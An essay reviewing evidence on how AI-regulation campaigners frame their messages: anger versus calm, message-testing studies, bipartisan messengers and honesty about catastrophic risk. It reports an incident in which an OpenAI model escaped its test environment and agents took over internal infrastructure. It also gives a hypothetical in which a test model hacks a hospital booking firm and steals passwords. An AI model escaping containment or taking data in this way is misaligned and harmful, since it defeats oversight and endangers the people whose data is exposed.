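Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, accept that outrage can motivate people but doubt that people put it to good use on social media. Anger makes people worse at judging risks and long-term consequences. And because expressing anger online takes almost no effort, people find it harder to tell which causes most deserve it. For example, when they wrote, 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents, while many people were furious that President Trump had called Stormy Daniels "Horseface". Online anger also drives people out of the debate. In a survey they cite, 27% of American adults had refrained from posting something after witnessing harassment.

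Going viral may not make outrage more convincing. *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes experiments in which people saw others condemning an offensive post. Those who saw viral outrage were no more likely to condemn or punish the poster than those who saw non-viral outrage.

The equal pay research is about people who had reason to feel wronged themselves, so it probably applies better to an illustrator whose drawings a company used without permission than to someone worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The peacemaking experiments measured support for a policy, which is closer to what AI campaigners want, but their participants were already living with the conflict.

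Anger might also be justified even when it doesn't work. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan calls anger "apt" when it is a fitting response to a real wrong. In *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), an interview about her paper of the same name, she discusses a 1965 debate in which the conservative William F. Buckley warned the writer James Baldwin that Black Americans' anger would be counterproductive. She thinks Buckley gave this warning because he knew how productive that anger was. AI companies have a similar interest in telling their critics to calm down, so critics shouldn't accept that advice just because it sounds practical.

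Srinivasan accepts that apt anger can backfire, most often when no organized movement exists to channel it. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, goes further and argues that we ought to abandon anger even when it rests on an accurate judgment of wrongdoing. Whichever view is right, anger needs a real wrong and an organization that can use it. A campaign for a specific bill after a company has clearly broken a promise meets both conditions, but a general warning about the next decade usually doesn't meet either.

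### Three tests of messages about AI

Groups that want AI regulation have begun testing what to say. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups whose members used dials to register their reactions as they listened. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had people choose repeatedly between short messages about AI's harms.

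| Test | Participants | Sponsor | What did best | What did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagious, July and August 2026 | Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women; no numbers given | None named | Present problems, then a real incident, then future catastrophe | Among conservatives, warnings from the heads of AI companies |
| Russell and colleagues, December 2025 | 1,000 registered voters from an online panel | Navigator Research, a progressive project | Protecting consumers and making companies pay their share (net +44) | Slowing or stopping construction (net +4) |
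| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 Americans from online panels | Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety | Jobs and children | Existential risk |

Engagious expected from the start that people would take catastrophe more seriously if they first heard about problems they already had, such as job losses, data centers and harm to children. In the first round, the script followed these problems with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second round, the script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

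Engagious credits the incident with a sizable effect, and it may be right. But the firm also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. It also added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious describes no group that heard the same material in a different order, so its tests are weak evidence for starting with present problems.

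The firm also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants found many of its arguments weak. A script that an AI company had paid professionals to write might have done better.

Russell and colleagues tested each reply against the claim that data centers boost the economy, create good local jobs and help the country compete with China. The net score is the share who sided with the reply minus the share who sided with the claim. The more moderate reply scored 40 points higher, but this can't show whether its policy or its tone made the difference, because the replies differed in both. The less popular reply proposed to "slow or stop" building and also complained about "rampant construction" and billionaires getting richer. The more popular reply called for companies to pay their fair share, which also implied that they were treating people unfairly. To separate the two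 effects, a pollster would also have to test an angry demand for fair payment and a polite request to stop building.

Public opinion has also shifted since this result. In December, most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers, and 36% supported one in their community while 32% opposed it. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from July 2026 in which 70% of voters opposed a local data center and 30% favored one. If the voters who were unsure in December had split evenly, opposition would have risen only to 48%. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also announced a bill to halt data center construction. A message about stopping construction might therefore do much better than +4 now, particularly with Democrats.

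Of the three, the test by Trippenbach and colleagues had the most careful design. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. They had to choose between messages, so they couldn't rate them all highly. But this method only ranks the messages against one another, so a message could come last and still be persuasive.

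Warnings about catastrophe can change people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe risks from AI. Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, only some of which described it in human terms ("how they think"), and the wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style, though they didn't test angry wording.

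The jobs messages may also be less useful than their ranking suggests. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that ranks first in a survey about what would make people act could therefore prompt them to retrain rather than call their senator.

### Why a winning message may not change a law

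All these tests made sure people paid attention, which a real feed doesn't. In a focus group, one confident person can sway the others, and the participants are too few to represent the public. Focus groups can still be useful for finding out which words confuse people or what objections they raise.

The effects of a single message are also usually small, and in Battiston and colleagues' experiment they didn't last. *Persuasion and Messaging Effects on Climate and Political Attitudes*, a researcher's notes on recent work, describes a much larger test of the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages. According to the notes, six changed several attitudes by only 1 to 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes, and one backfired.

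Someone who remembers a message about AI may still vote based on the cost of living. Legislators listen to party leaders, donors and industry as well as voters, and may never learn that opinion in their district has moved by 2 points. A campaign could test its effect on votes by randomly choosing which districts receive its advertisements and comparing the results. An effect on federal law is harder to test because there is only one Congress, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the campaign.

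### Which choices have evidence behind them?

The best-supported approach is to use messengers from both parties, and the evidence for it includes Kahan's experiment with swapped experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in several countries supported policies from bipartisan coalitions and nonpartisan experts more widely than policies from one side's politicians. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that few scientific papers appear in both Republican and Democratic policy documents, but those few are unusually influential. They are probably influential partly because they were important to begin with. An AI safety group should still try to find a conservative and a liberal who will present the same findings, rather than rely on the heads of AI companies.

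For similar reasons, it is sensible to keep AI governance from becoming a single party's cause, though the evidence is mostly historical, such as Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change. Communicators can't keep AI out of politics entirely. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes conservatives' complaints about biased chatbots and liberals' suspicion of Silicon Valley executives. Refusing to work with either party would be a mistake, since only politicians can pass laws. A group can give both parties the same briefing and the same draft bill, and leave the president's name out of its advertisements unless the message is about something he did.

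Separating a finding from a policy demand would let people accept one without the other. The parties often agree more about what AI does than about what the government should do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found this pattern in surveys from 2022 and 2023, as Jacobson and colleagues did among state legislators. A Republican mayor who dislikes regulation might accept a report on AI fraud if it didn't end by calling for a new agency. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI, and the petition study suggests a drawback, since readers of a report without a demand have nothing to act on. One solution is to publish a specific demand separately. Engagious found conservatives more receptive to particular measures, such as making companies report incidents, than to "more regulation" in general.

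Brady, Luo and colleagues found that people on social media tend to overestimate how angry others are, and correct figures may help. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) supports the general idea, but applying it to AI is still guesswork. The correction would be easy to write because majorities of both parties want more regulation. To be honest, it would also have to say that Democrats are more alarmed about the risks.

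The evidence for moral reframing, or arguing for a cause in terms of the audience's own values, has recently weakened. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, first published in 2016, is a well-known study of environmental appeals based on conservative values. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated the research in two studies, reported in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, and the appeals did not narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives. Telling Republicans that AI safety is patriotic may do no harm, but a campaign shouldn't expect much from it.

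Communicators may not need moral language to persuade people. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 4,756 Americans on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both moral and nonmoral messages were persuasive. But the moral messages also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which can make them less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral messages made people see it less that way. This is the most relevant research on wording for AI governance, because hiring algorithms are often AI systems and laws usually require compromise. Someone who wants an outright ban may see less willingness to compromise as an advantage.

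There is less evidence about whether stating uncertainty persuades people. The best reason to state it is that the known facts change. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that OpenAI revealed new details about the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, including that its agents had taken over some internal infrastructure. A group that says which facts it doesn't yet know can add such details without retracting anything. Some of the public may also welcome a focus on evidence. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans want 57% of the focus of policy debates to be on science and 42% on the public's values. That preference is mild, and people who express it in a survey may still not like reading about uncertainty.

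### One incident, two notices

Imagine that an AI company called Larkmoor tests a model's hacking skills on May 4. It means to run the test offline but leaves it connected to the internet, and the model breaks into a hospital booking company and copies 1,200 people's passwords. Larkmoor notices nine days later and tells the booking company the next day. Nobody knows yet whether anyone has used the passwords. A campaign group might write:

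> This is shameful. Larkmoor's AI broke into a hospital booking company and took 1,200 people's passwords, and Larkmoor didn't even notice for nine days. Its bosses will gamble with anyone's private life to win their race. Congress must punish them and ban these tests now.

A plain version might read:

> On May 4, an AI model that Larkmoor was testing broke into a hospital booking company and copied 1,200 people's passwords. Larkmoor had left the test connected to the internet by mistake. Larkmoor noticed the break-in nine days later and told the booking company the next day. We don't yet know whether anyone has used the passwords. If you have an account, you should change your password now.

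The outraged notice has at least two moral-emotional words, "shameful" and "punish". If each word increases shares by 13%, the notice would get about 28% more shares than the same text without them. If readership grew in proportion, the outraged notice would prompt more people to act unless its readers were at least 22% less likely to act. The petition study gives no reason to expect such a large drop. Readers of the outraged notice also learn who was responsible and what they should demand.

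Nothing in it about the break-in is false, but it offers no evidence about the bosses' motives. Larkmoor could defend those motives and shift the argument away from its nine-day delay. The demand is also open to challenge, because companies use such tests to find dangerous abilities before they release a model, so a ban might make AI less safe. A reader who realizes this may dismiss the whole notice. The notice also doesn't tell patients whose passwords were stolen what to do.

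The plain notice is more useful to that patient, and a legislator from either party could forward it without endorsing a ban. But it may sound routine. Although "by mistake" is true, a hurried reader could assume the notice describes an ordinary data leak and soon forget it.

A better notice would keep the plain version's facts and add whatever criticism of Larkmoor those facts support. It could say, "Larkmoor failed to check that its test was offline, and took nine days to notice the break-in." This would hold the company responsible without guessing at its motives. The group could then publish a separate proposal that companies monitor such tests as they run and report any break-in within a day.

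### What if nobody sees the calm version?

Campaigners reasonably worry that a careful notice does no good if nobody reads it, while an angry post can alert people who would never open a report. Calm messages don't always get more agreement in tests, either. In Toscano and Stone's survey, Senator Hawley's angry statement about AI was one of the two with the highest net agreement.

However, advocacy groups can reach people without provoking outrage. In the petition study, group and prosocial language did not reduce a petition's reposts. A surprising fact in a headline can also attract attention without insulting anyone. Groups can also pay for an audience, as ControlAI does.

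How much reach matters depends on the audience. Advocates who want to change the reporting rules for AI companies may need to convince a few dozen legislators and their staff, who are more likely to read a short memo from a trusted colleague than a viral post. Getting 28% more shares would do little to help these advocates, and a reputation for exaggeration could lose them a meeting. A campaign to make AI an election issue needs to reach millions of people, so it has a stronger reason to use anger, provided that the anger is based on accurate claims and has a clear target.

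### Playing down the danger

The opposite mistake is to avoid division by leaving out whatever sounds alarming. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of existential risk, and hope the resulting pressure will lead to rules that reduce AI's risks more broadly. It might, but it could also produce only a retraining program and age limits for chatbots, which would do little to stop an AI system from helping someone make a virus. Voters who had heard only about jobs would then have no reason to think more rules were needed.

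Someone who believes AI could kill everyone but talks in public only about electricity bills is hiding the main reason for their campaign. Opponents would be right to point this out, and people who felt misled might distrust their next warning. Engagious's script is more honest because it begins with familiar problems but goes on to catastrophe. Its participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so campaigners probably don't have to exaggerate the danger to win that support.

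Groups can describe an extreme danger in calm language. "We think there is a 10% chance that this technology will kill most people" contains no insult and favors neither party, but it is far more alarming than calling a chief executive shameful. A group that believes that figure should publish it with its reasons. It can choose a messenger whom Republicans trust, but it should give them the same figure it gives everyone else.

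The same goes for Larkmoor. If its records show that the model found real patients' names, noted that they looked real, and carried on, that fact belongs in the first paragraph of the plain notice. It would make the notice much more frightening and might also make readers angry.
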